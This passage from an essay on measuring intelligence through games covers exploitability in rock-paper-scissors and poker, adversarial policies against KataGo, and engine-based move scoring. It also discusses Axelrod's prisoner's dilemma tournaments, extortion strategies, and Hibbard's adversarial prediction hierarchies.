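| Shofar | 152.0 | 16.9 | 135.1 |
| Phasenbott | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Random play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

Random play can't be exploited, so its loss of 9.3 is due to chance. Phasenbott, the runner-up in 1999, won 80 points more per match than Shofar but was much easier to exploit, so Shofar ranks higher when both measures count equally. The top two programs did well on both measures, so exploiting others doesn't always make a program easy to exploit in practice. PopRL, the best learning agent the researchers trained, won slightly more on average (258) than Iocaine Powder but lost more to its worst opponent (11), and its combined score was just below Iocaine Powder's.

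The figures for the worst opponent are probably too low, because they include only opponents that were already in the collection, and most of those weren't designed to beat one particular program. When Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each program separately, the average loss to the worst opponent rose from 316 to 420. Even these agents had to learn from experience, whereas an opponent with a copy of Greenberg's code could predict every move that Greenberg didn't choose at random. Exploitability is defined over all possible opponents, so it shouldn't depend on the pool, but an evaluator can usually estimate it only from the opponents that somebody has thought to try.

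Even the random player can be exploited if its moves come from a predictable source. Tim Dierks's program Nostradamus worked out the state of the tournament's random number generator and beat the random player in every round. Billings kept it out of the official contest but declared it the winner of an unofficial class of its own. Yudkowsky thought contests with fixed rules fail to measure creative shortcuts like this one.

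### Two winners in computer poker

The Annual Computer Poker Competition also ranked programs in two ways. In the *total bankroll* ranking, the program that won the most chips from all its opponents came first. The *instant run-off* repeatedly removed the program with the worst results and recalculated the totals among the rest.

Total bankroll and run-off scoring can produce different winners with only three programs. Suppose Sound beats Exploiter by 10 chips and Weak by 20, while Exploiter beats Weak by 100. Exploiter finishes with 90 chips, Sound with 30 and Weak with −120, so Exploiter wins on total bankroll because it takes so many chips from Weak. In the run-off, Weak goes out first, and then Sound wins because it beats Exploiter.

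In 2010, scoring computer poker programs by total bankroll and by run-off produced different winners. The Computer Poker Research Group (2010) at the University of Alberta reported that in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, the program PULPO won on total bankroll and Rockhopper won the run-off. In the version without fixed bet sizes, Carnegie Mellon University's Tartanian4 came first on total bankroll and third in the run-off, while the Alberta group's Hyperborean came third on total bankroll and first in the run-off.

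Those last results are an imperfect comparison, because both universities entered different versions of their programs under the two rules. That choice suggests they expected the rules to reward different ways of playing. At the first competition, in 2006, Alberta had already entered a separate variant of Hyperborean in each of the two tournaments, as Littman and Zinkevich describe. In 2007 the organisers named the divisions "Equilibrium" and "Bankroll", and the Computer Poker Research Group lists different winners for them in the fixed-bet game.

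The effect can be large for a single program. In *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, a program called Intermission won under both the total-bankroll and run-off rules. PokerBot5 was practically level with it on total bankroll, with average winnings of 327 to Intermission's 330 and a margin of error of about 11 on each, but came fifth in the run-off. Much of PokerBot5's total must have come from programs that the run-off had already removed.

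Neither ranking measures exploitability. A run-off tests a program against the strongest entrants, but those entrants weren't designed to beat it in particular. An equilibrium player also wouldn't necessarily finish in the middle of the ranking by total bankroll. In rock, paper, scissors, every move averages 0 against the random player, so its opponents can't do better or worse by changing their play. But poker has bad moves, such as folding an unbeatable hand, and an equilibrium player profits from them without looking for them, though not as much as a player who changes strategy to encourage more of the same mistakes.

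### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

Go programs are superhuman by almost any ordinary test, so one might expect them to be hard to exploit. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround territory and capture groups of the other's stones. KataGo, the strongest freely available program, explores possible continuations before each move, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches.

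Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo. A Go program normally learns by playing against itself, but the attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's moves, though it had no access to the network's weights.

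The first attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a much more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level well above the best human players. With 10 million visits per move, which could take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost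 the ring.

Amateurs can beat this attacker. Its moves work only against an opponent that doesn't notice the danger to the ring, and a human player can see it and protect the stones in time. The trick is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used its method without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

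These results put a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the second attacker averaged about 0.95 per game at 4,096 visits. Two perfect players who swapped colours would average 0, so KataGo's exploitability was at least about 0.95. By this measure alone, one of the best Go players in the world was almost as bad as a rock-paper-scissors bot that always plays rock, which has an exploitability of 1.

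Exploitability alone is not very informative in complicated games. Nobody plays Go perfectly, so a perfect opponent might beat every human and every program almost every time, and they would all have an exploitability close to 1. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) therefore asked more practical questions: whether an opponent could make a program commit blunders that a human wouldn't, how much computing power it took to train such an opponent, and whether more search could protect the program.

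They tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions containing these rings to its training games. The resulting network never lost to the original attacker. But a retrained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits. Against the December 2023 network, another attacker won 91% at 512 visits with a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.
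- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096.
- They built a professional-level Go program around a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's network design was the cause. It lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits to an attacker retrained against it.

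The defences helped by making successful attacks harder to carry out or less reliable. It was also easy to protect a program against any fixed attack, but a small change to the ring, which makes no real difference to a human, could defeat the protection. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training by self-play, because opponents that share a program's blind spot never exploit it. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or with methods that aim more directly at equilibrium, but they didn't test either.

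The newest KataGo network in these tests is from May 2024, so the tests don't show how easy the current one is to beat. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) still used the original attack as a leading example of how a weak player can beat a very strong one.

### Which side is stronger

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. As the previous section described, cycles like this are supposed to become rarer near the top of games like Go. The attack doesn't contradict that finding, because the attacker isn't near the top, but it means that a search among players of similar skill can miss the cycles that matter most.

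Whether KataGo or the attacker gets the higher rating depends on the pool of players. Suppose both enter a round-robin tournament with nine amateurs who always lose to KataGo and always beat the attacker. KataGo wins about 9 of its 10 games and the attacker wins about 1. If the pool is instead nine copies of KataGo, the attacker and one amateur, the attacker wins nearly 9 of its 10 games and each copy of KataGo wins about 5.

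KataGo is the stronger Go player in the usual sense, because it does well against a much wider range of opponents. This judgement applies the absolute standard to opponents instead of tasks. The attacker's wins are still real. Someone who needed to beat KataGo would do better to choose the attacker, and someone relying on KataGo in a match with a prize would have reason to worry about who else had access to a copy.

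We should also distinguish the attacker's policy from the training process that produced it. The policy contains one trick and can't adapt to an opponent who avoids it. The training process found that trick in a program that people had used and studied for years, then found variations each time someone repaired the program. Iocaine Powder and Greenberg combine the two, since they find an opponent's weakness during the match. A single win rate doesn't show whether a program learned the weakness or happened to start with the right counter, so a test of the ability to exploit opponents should give a program unfamiliar opponents and measure how quickly its results improve.

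### Scoring the moves instead of the result

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by ignoring who won and judging each move with a stronger program, called the *reference engine*. A chess game has only one result but dozens of moves, so this method needs fewer games to separate skill from luck. It can also compare players who never met, and nobody can change a player's score by adding copies of an opponent.

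Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist known for investigating cheating at chess, developed *intrinsic ratings* of this kind with Guy Haworth. Their model predicts how likely a player is to choose each legal move. If the move that the engine rates highest has probability *p*₀, then a move that the engine rates δ worse has probability

*p* = *p*₀^(e^((δ/*s*)^*c*)).

The two numbers that describe the player are *s*, sensitivity, and *c*, consistency. A player with a smaller *s* notices smaller differences between moves. Suppose there are only two legal moves and one is worse by half a pawn. With *s* equal to half a pawn, the player finds the better move about two-thirds of the time. If *s* is half as large and *c* is 1, this rises to about 80%.

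Regan and Haworth fitted these numbers to games between players with known Elo ratings, which let them estimate anyone's Elo rating from the quality of their moves. They found that players with a given rating had made moves of about the same quality over several decades, so chess ratings had inflated little or not at all. Elo ratings alone can't show this, because they only measure players relative to others in the same pool.

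Judging only the moves leaves out whether they worked. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, proposed a measure called *Game Intelligence* that includes both. For each move, the engine estimates the expected result after the best move and after the one the player chose. If these are 0.6 and 0.5, the player has lost 0.1 points. The sum of these losses over a game is the *game point loss*, and

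raw Game Intelligence = result − game point loss,

where the result is 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A player who wins with a game point loss of 0.4 gets 0.6. Ismail usually adjusts the raw score for the opponent's rating, and then rescales it like an IQ score, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

Ismail applied this to about 22 million chess games. In world championship games, Magnus Carlsen had the highest score, 161, followed by Viswanathan Anand with 159, although Anand's moves were slightly more accurate. In a larger set of elite games, Carlsen, Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov all scored 157, although Fischer's average loss was 0.75 points per game and Carlsen's was 0.66. Ismail suggests that Fischer made up the difference by playing moves that caused his opponents to make more mistakes. That is plausible, but weaker opposition could also have raised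 a player's score, because Ismail did not adjust for opponents' ratings in these games out of concern about rating inflation.

The main objection to engine-based measures is that they penalise a move chosen to exploit a particular opponent. As Ismail points out, engines evaluate positions as if they were playing against themselves. Suppose a player can take a certain draw, worth 0.5, or set a trap that the engine values at 0.4. This opponent will fall for the trap and lose 55% of the time, and will win the rest. The trap's expected result is therefore 0.55, which makes it the better choice, but a measure based only on accuracy deducts 0.1 for it.

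Game Intelligence reduces this problem but does not remove it. If neither player makes another mistake that affects this player's score, the draw earns 0.5. The trap earns an average of 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45, so the draw still scores higher. The trap would raise the player's score only if it worked more than 60% of the time. Ismail notes that elite players often know the engine's preferred moves in advance and that these moves tend to lead to draws, so deliberately departing from them is a normal part of trying to win.

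The Go attacks are an extreme case. If KataGo were the reference engine, it would count few of its own moves as mistakes, since it chooses moves that it rates highly. It would rate the attacker's position as hopeless before the attacker won. The loser could therefore rank far above the winner on accuracy. Adding the game's result to the score would help, but the attacker would still lose points for the moves that won the game.

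The reference engine also has to be stronger than the players it evaluates. When Ismail scored games between chess engines, the leading engine, Stockfish, had an average game point loss of −0.14. A negative loss means that the reference engine rated the position after Stockfish's move higher than the position after its own preferred move. A player who understands the game better than the reference engine could raise their score by choosing moves that the engine overrates. Ismail calls a measure *gamingproof* if players can't improve their expected score by deliberately playing a move they believe is inferior, and shows that Game Intelligence can lose this property when the player is better than the engine.

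An evaluator could instead use an engine that predicts how the actual opponent will play and values each move by its expected result against that opponent. Against the bot that plays too much rock, such an engine would value paper at 0.4, rock at 0 and scissors at −0.4, whereas an engine that assumes equilibrium play would value all three at 0. But the evaluator would need an accurate model of every opponent, and scores would again depend on which opponents each player had faced.

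## Beating the opponent and maximising payoff in games that are not zero-sum

Outside zero-sum games, a player can beat every opponent and still score less in total than any of them. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

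### Winning both matches and finishing last

In the iterated version, the same two players play many rounds and can react to each other's earlier moves. *Tit for tat* is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Suppose two tit-for-tat players and one player who always defects play ten-round matches against each other. The tit-for-tat players cooperate with each other throughout and get 30 points each. Against the defector, each tit-for-tat player loses the first round 5–0, and then both sides defect for nine rounds, so the defector wins 14 to 9.

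| Players | Total for each tit-for-tat player | Total for each defector |
|---|---|---|
| Two tit for tat, one defector | 30 + 9 = 39 | 14 + 14 = 28 |
| One tit for tat, two defectors | 9 + 9 = 18 | 14 + 10 = 24 |

With two tit-for-tat players, the defector wins both its matches but finishes last in total points. If a second defector replaces one of them, the defectors finish ahead, because the remaining tit-for-tat player has nobody to cooperate with. With just one partner, a tit-for-tat player would finish ahead of as many as eleven defectors, by 129 points to 128.

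The defector's 14 points are also a low score against tit for tat. A player who knew the opponent's rule and the length of the match would cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, winning 32 to 27. This player and the defector both beat tit for tat by 5 points, so a measure based only on the margin would rate them equally, although the first earned more than twice as many points.

### Axelrod's tournaments

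In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts on the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs to a tournament. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes the rules and reanalyses the results. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Under the rules, each entrant's goal was to maximise their total points. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each from a match, and two that always defected would get 200 each.

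Tit for tat was the simplest entry and came first, with an average of 504 points per match. A program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect. Tit for tat won again when Axelrod ran a second tournament with 63 programs, whose designers had seen a detailed analysis of the first. He also made the length of each match random, so that programs couldn't plan to defect in the last round.

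Tit for tat earned the most points in Axelrod's first tournament without being able to beat any opponent. It defects only after its opponent has, so it can draw level but never take the lead. When Rapoport and colleagues ranked the programs by matches won, tit for tat came last with none. A program called Joss, twelfth on points, won the most matches, beating 12 of its 14 opponents. It beat tit for tat by 230 to 225, in a match where steady cooperation would have given each program 600. Programs that won more matches did not generally earn more points. The rank correlation between points and wins was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and among the 223 programs in a 2004 tournament it was −0.45. Some programs do well on both measures, such as Tideman and Chieruzzi's, which finished second on each in the first tournament.

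Rapoport and colleagues find it odd to rank entrants by total points, since football leagues don't rank teams by goals scored. This doesn't seem to me a good criticism of the rules, because football teams score goals in order to win, whereas Axelrod had told entrants to collect points. But Rapoport and colleagues also observe that most of the programs seem to have been designed to win individual matches, so even experts who knew the rules may have confused winning matches with collecting points.

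Rapoport and colleagues' stronger criticism is that tit for tat's first place depended on the design of the tournament. Two lower-ranked programs, by Downing and Graaskamp, largely decided the order among the top eight. Rapoport and colleagues also tried a two-stage format, in which the winners of three groups of five programs met in a final. Across all 756,756 ways of dividing the programs into groups, tit for tat won 11% of the time and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%. When only the top eight played each other, tit for tat tied for last place. The nice programs as a group did much better, winning 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments.

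Later programs have also outperformed tit for tat. *A new preprint* (2025) reports the largest tournament of this kind so far, in which the best entry from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th. Almost all of the top fifteen were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful behaviour.

### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that can control the relationship between the two players' scores, whatever the opponent does. An *extortion strategy* does this with the players' surpluses. A player's surplus is its average payoff per round minus the 1 point that it would get from mutual defection. As *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) explains, the extortioner's surplus exceeds the opponent's by a fixed percentage. To get three times the opponent's surplus, for example, an extortioner can choose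 its next move at random with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Chance of cooperating next | Change in cooperation | Own surplus minus 3 × opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows the change from the extortioner's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, to its chance of cooperating next. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because the extortioner can't keep becoming more or less cooperative forever. Each number in the last column is 26 times the change beside it, so that column also averages zero. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore three times the opponent's.

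Against an extortioner, an opponent who always defects gets 1 point a round, while one who always cooperates gets 1.91 and the extortioner gets 3.73. Press and Dyson showed that constant cooperation is the opponent's best response, so an opponent who adapts to earn as much as possible loses by the widest margin. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) reports their conclusion that the extortioner's strategy will dominate any opponent that adapts in this way.

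An extortioner does much worse against tit for tat. Tit for tat never falls more than 5 points behind, so over a long match the two players' average scores must be equal. Since the extortioner's surplus must also be three times its opponent's, both surpluses must be zero, and each player averages 1 point a round. Two extortioners also hold each other to 1 point a round.

Suppose an extortioner, two tit-for-tat players and a player who always cooperates play long matches against each other. The cooperator's average payoffs from its three matches add up to 3 + 3 + 1.91 = 7.91, each tit-for-tat player's to 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, and the extortioner's to 3.73 + 1 + 1 = 5.73. The extortioner finishes last overall even though it has the only clear win in the tournament, against the cooperator, who finishes first.

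Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found a similar pattern in 2012, when they reran Axelrod's tournament with some of the new strategies added. A *generous* strategy, which accepts the larger share of any shortfall from the mutual cooperation payoff and so can't win a long match, had the highest total. Their extortionate strategy won more matches but had a lower total.

Extortion also tends to fail when successful strategies multiply, because extortioners then meet each other more often. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that generous strategies dominate in all but the smallest evolving populations.

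### The Southampton team

Researchers could enter more than one program in a 2004 competition held to mark the anniversary of Axelrod's work, and a team from the University of Southampton used this to win. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* how their programs recognised each other by opening every match with an agreed sequence of moves. If an ordinary team member recognised the team's leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, so the leader got 5 points a round and the member got 0. Ordinary members cooperated with each other and defected against programs outside the team, which kept rivals' scores down.

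Slany and Kienreich report in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that 112 of the 223 entries came from Southampton, which matches the four teams of 28 that Rogers and colleagues describe. Southampton's programs took the top three places in the league with standard rules. The winner scored 117,057 points, and the best program from outside Southampton scored 100,611. Grossman (2004) reports in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* that the bottom of the table contained many Southampton programs that had sacrificed their own scores.

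In the league where some moves went wrong at random, the University of Southampton's winning leader played tit for tat against programs it didn't recognise, although the university (2004) announced that its solution beat tit for tat. Rogers and colleagues measured the team's contribution in an experiment with 18 rival programs and a 10% chance that any move would go wrong. A leader with four helpers averaged 2.57 points a round, while an ordinary tit-for-tat player in the same tournament averaged 2.10. Both used the same rule against outsiders, so the leader's advantage came from its helpers.

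The Southampton team also affected how its rivals ranked. GRIM, the best program from outside the team, cooperates until its opponent first defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Slany and Kienreich attribute its success largely to the many Southampton programs that always defected against outsiders, since GRIM spent few moves cooperating with them. Slany and Kienreich had entered their own team and asked for more than 10,000 copies of one helper program, but the organisers allowed only one. They also proved that no general procedure can detect every case of secret collusion.

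### When survival depends on relative payoff

Most of these results favour players who earn a lot over players who win matches, but the highest earners don't always survive. The economist Milton Friedman suggested that the firms that survive competition are those that behave as if they were maximising profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this isn't true in general. A firm with enough market power to affect its rivals' profits can improve its relative position through *spite*, which means giving up some profit to reduce its rivals' profits by more.

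Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. In equilibrium each firm makes 30 units, the price is 40, and each earns 900. If one firm raises its output to 45, the price falls to 25. That firm now earns 675 and its rival earns 450. The firm has reduced its own profit by 225, but it now earns more than its rival, whose profit has fallen by 450.

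If the less profitable firm is more likely to fail, selection favours the firm that makes 45 units. Formally, let π(*x*, *y*) be the payoff from choosing *x* against an opponent who chooses *y*. An action *x*\* survives this kind of selection between two players if

π(*x*\*, *x*) ≥ π(*x*, *x*\*) for every alternative *x*,

so that nobody can get ahead of a player who chooses *x*\*. Schaffer observed that this is the same as a symmetric equilibrium of the game in which each player tries to maximise relative payoff. Here *x*\* is 45 units. If both firms make that many, the price falls to 10 and neither earns anything.

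Spite works best in small populations. If a player gives up *c* units to reduce the payoff of one of its *n* rivals by *h* units, the rivals' average falls by *h*/*n*, so the player gains on the average rival only if *h*/*n* exceeds *c*. Choosing deal Y in the first section's bargaining example lowers A's payoff by 3 units and B's by 7, so it improves A's relative position if A has one or two rivals but not if A has three. In the market example, spite lowers every rival's profit, but each firm has less effect on the price as the number of firms grows. With nine firms, the equilibrium output is 9 units each and the output favoured by selection is 10, so the two goals lead to almost the same behaviour.

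The argument also assumes that survival depends on relative profit. If firms instead need a certain income to pay their debts, a spiteful firm could ruin itself along with its rival. But where selection works by rank, the survivors may be more spiteful than their competitors rather than better at achieving their goals.

### A simple rule that is hard to beat

A rival can limit a spiteful player's lead by copying that player. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) grew out of an experiment in which people played a market game like the one above against several computer programs. On average, people easily beat every program except one that imitated whichever player had done better in the previous round.

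The rule applies to *symmetric* two-player games, in which both players have the same actions and the same payoffs for choosing them. After each round, the imitator copies the opponent's action if the opponent earned strictly more, and otherwise repeats its own. Duersch and colleagues asked how far ahead an opponent could get if she knew this rule and the imitator's first action, never made a mistake, and had unlimited patience. She has a *money pump* if her total lead can grow without limit.

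They proved that, in a symmetric game with finitely many actions, an opponent has a money pump against the imitator if and only if the game's relative payoffs contain a *generalised rock-paper-scissors* pattern. This is a set of actions in which each one loses to another in the set.

In the proof, the opponent gains on the imitator only by choosing an action that beats the imitator's current one, which the imitator then copies. To gain again, she needs another action that beats the one she just used. Choosing a losing action doesn't help, because the imitator won't copy it. With finitely many actions, she can keep gaining forever only if the winning actions eventually form a cycle. Conversely, if every action in some set loses to another in the set, and the imitator starts with one of them, the opponent can keep gaining by always choosing an action in the set that beats the imitator's current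 one.

In many games the imitator is *essentially unbeatable*, meaning the opponent's total lead never exceeds the largest lead possible in a single round. This holds for every symmetric game with two actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent can defect once against a cooperating imitator and lead by 5 points. The imitator then defects forever, and the opponent can't increase her lead.

It also holds when each action has a fixed strength *f*, and the lead from choosing *x* against *y* is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*). In the two-firm market, the strength of making *q* units is 90*q* − *q*², which is highest at 45. If an imitator is making 30 units, its opponent can gain a lead of 2,025 − 1,800 = 225 by making 45. The imitator then copies this, and the opponent can't increase the lead any further. Duersch and colleagues show that public goods games, arms races and several other standard economic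 games also have this form.

Tit for tat, which copies the opponent whether or not she did better, has the same protection in these games. If it starts with action *y*₀ and the opponent plays *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₂, her total lead is

[*f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*y*₀)] + [*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₀)] + [*f*(*x*₂) − *f*(*x*₁)] = *f*(*x*₂) − *f*(*y*₀).

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total is no more than she could have gained in one round. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) proved that tit for tat is essentially unbeatable in exactly these games, called symmetric two-player *exact potential games*.

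The guarantees have several exceptions:

- In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can beat an imitator that starts with rock by playing paper, then scissors, then rock, and so on. She wins every round.
- The theorem doesn't cover asymmetric games, in which copying the opponent's action may be impossible or useless.
- With three players, two can cooperate against an imitator. In a market with the same costs and prices as above, they first make 22.5 units each while the imitator makes none. The imitator copies them, and one of them then floods the market while the other makes nothing. Everyone who produced loses money, so the imitator copies the firm that made nothing, and the cycle starts again.
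- The treatment of ties matters. In some price-setting games, an imitator that copied an equally successful opponent would be open to a money pump.

### Whether an unbeaten record shows ability

These results support an argument against using an unbeaten record as evidence of intelligence:

1. In many games, an imitator can't fall far behind any opponent.
2. Imitation requires very little ability.
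3. If a player with very little ability can be sure of a result, achieving that result isn't evidence of a strong decision algorithm.

It follows that avoiding defeat in these games isn't evidence of a strong decision algorithm.

Duersch and colleagues proved the first premise only for certain games. Their proof doesn't extend to Go, where complete strategies can form enormous cycles and a player can't copy an opponent's whole strategy after seeing one game. Nobody knows a trivial rule that avoids losing to strong Go players, so an unbeaten record at Go is still impressive.

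The second premise is clearly true in the prisoner's dilemma, where the imitator only has to compare two payoffs and remember one move. It is less clearly true in business, where a firm may need considerable skill to find out what a more successful rival is doing and copy it.

The third premise holds because an unbeaten record is evidence of ability only if able players are more likely than others to have one. If able players and imitators both avoid defeat 90% of the time, the record doesn't help to distinguish them. An imitator can even have a better record than a player with a better policy. Suppose an opponent in the two-firm market always makes 45 units. The best response is to make 22.5, which earns 506 a round but loses because the opponent earns 1,013. An imitator soon copies the 45 units, and from then on earns nothing and draws every round.

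In the prisoner's dilemma, even a long list of wins can be weak evidence of intelligence, because a player that always defects never scores less than its opponent and beats anyone who ever cooperates. This doesn't show that wins are never informative, or that losing is a sign of intelligence, since many weak players lose too.

Organisers can try to avoid the problem by ranking players on total payoff instead of matches won, as Axelrod did. If points represent what each player wants, a player's average score measures its expected utility over the pool. This is a good reason to prefer total payoff, but organisers who use it accept that beating opponents isn't what matters. The score still depends on the pool, as the reversal between tit for tat and the defectors shows.

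Another problem is that a prize for first place gives players a reason to pursue rank instead of points. When a Southampton helper program let its leader exploit it, the two got 5 points a round between them, one fewer than if they had cooperated. This made sense because the team wanted one program to finish first. If the organisers had paid the team for every point its programs earned, the team would have lost money by doing this. Paying by the point would therefore better measure how well entrants maximise payoff, especially if the organisers also chose the opponents.

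Another reply is that people sometimes want rank itself. A candidate wants more votes than the other candidates, and two colleagues competing for one promotion may care only about who does better. Relative payoff is then the player's utility. But an unbeaten record still isn't evidence of intelligence, because the theorem shows that even an opponent who cares only about her lead can't get far ahead of an imitator in the games it covers.

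A player who wants to rank high also has to distinguish between beating one opponent and leading the whole table. In the first example, the constant defector beat both tit-for-tat players in their individual matches but finished 11 points behind each of them overall. If it had played tit for tat too, all three would have tied for first with 60 points.

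## Definitions of intelligence that contain opponents

An agent's tournament score depends on which other agents happen to enter. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by making the opponents part of the definition of intelligence, so that every agent faces the same ones. They then have to choose the opponents, which is much like choosing the environments in Legg and Hutter's measure.

### A game of matching bits

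In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), Hibbard studied a game between two programs, a *predictor* and an *evader*. In each round both choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins if the bits match, and the evader wins if they differ. Game theorists call this *matching pennies*. Each program has access to the other's earlier choices. The predictor *learns to predict* the evader if it wins every round after some point.

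Ordinary prediction doesn't involve an opponent. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a goalkeeper facing a penalty has to guess the aim of a kicker who is trying to make the guess wrong.

Hibbard's main result is that for any limit on computing time that a program can calculate, such as *n*² steps in round *n*, there is a predictor that learns to predict every evader that stays within the limit, and an evader that learns to evade every predictor that stays within it. In each round, the predictor simulates a growing list of possible evader programs, discards those that disagree with what the real evader has done so far, and copies the next bit of the first program left. A wrong program is discarded after its first mistake, so the predictor loses at most one round by copying it. Only finitely many programs come before the real evader's on the list, so the predictor eventually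 stops making mistakes. The winning evader uses the same method to predict the predictor, then outputs the opposite bit.

Both winners need far more computing time than the programs they beat, so Hibbard called the game a "computational resources arms race". These computing times are unrealistic. If the limit is 2ⁿ steps, by round 400 it exceeds 10¹²⁰, one estimate of the number of operations the universe has performed so far.

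Hibbard also experimented with simple programs that used lookup tables to learn their opponent's habits. Winning a round enlarged a program's table and losing shrank it. Over a broad range of settings, one program eventually took all the memory and kept it. This is weaker evidence of an arms race than the proof, because the rules gave memory to whichever program was already winning. More frequent random moves prevented the takeover. A player that chooses at random wins half the rounds on average, whatever its opponent does.

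### The highest level an agent can beat

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard turned the game into a measure of intelligence. He sorted evaders into levels by the resources they use, with each level including all the evaders in the levels below it. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader.

The simplest version limits memory. Level *m* contains every evader with at most *m* internal states. An evader with one state has no memory, so its next bit can depend only on the predictor's last bit, which counts as 0 before the first round. There are four such evaders. The table shows the first five rounds for a predictor that goes through them in the order listed.

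| Evader | Evader's bits | Predictor's bits | Rounds the predictor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| Always 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Copy the predictor's last bit | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| Reverse the predictor's last bit | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 and 3 |

From round 4 on, the predictor beats all four evaders, so it reaches level 1. It fails at level 2, which includes an evader that alternates between 0 and 1. That evader's moves rule out all four of the predictor's hypotheses by round 2, and the predictor then guesses 0 forever. Hibbard writes the full score as (*m*, *t*), where *t* is the round after which the agent makes no more mistakes at level *m*. This predictor scores (1, 3), and one that needed only two rounds to learn all four evaders would rank above it.

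Climbing the levels this way soon takes a lot of computing resources. There are (2*m*)²ᵐ ways to build an evader with *m* states, counting some that behave identically. That is 256 for two states and 10 billion for five, and Hibbard's predictor tracks every one it hasn't yet ruled out.

Another version limits running time instead of memory. Hibbard suggested starting with 100 levels that allow a fixed number of steps per round, followed by 100 in which the allowance grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Later levels use ever faster-growing functions of the number of rounds.

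Hibbard had criticised Legg and Hutter's measure for giving complex environments low weight and for counting early rewards, and he designed his own measure to correct both. An agent reaches a higher level by beating harder opponents, and its early mistakes affect only *t*. The measure also doesn't depend on a pool of entered opponents. Nobody can raise a predictor's level by entering copies of an evader it beats, because each level already includes every possible evader of that size.

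### Measuring growth instead of counting levels

Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, pointed out that the version based on running time combined two ideas. The first, more general idea is to judge a predictor by how quickly running times can grow among the evaders it beats. The second is to number the growth rates using a particular list of functions, and Hibbard's choice of list was somewhat arbitrary. Any other way of comparing growth rates gives another measure.

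A running time is O(*n*²), for example, if it eventually stays below some constant multiple of *n*². A predictor belongs to the class O(*n*²) if it learns to predict every evader with such a running time. This gives nested classes instead of a single score, since a predictor in the class O(*n*³) is also in O(*n*²).

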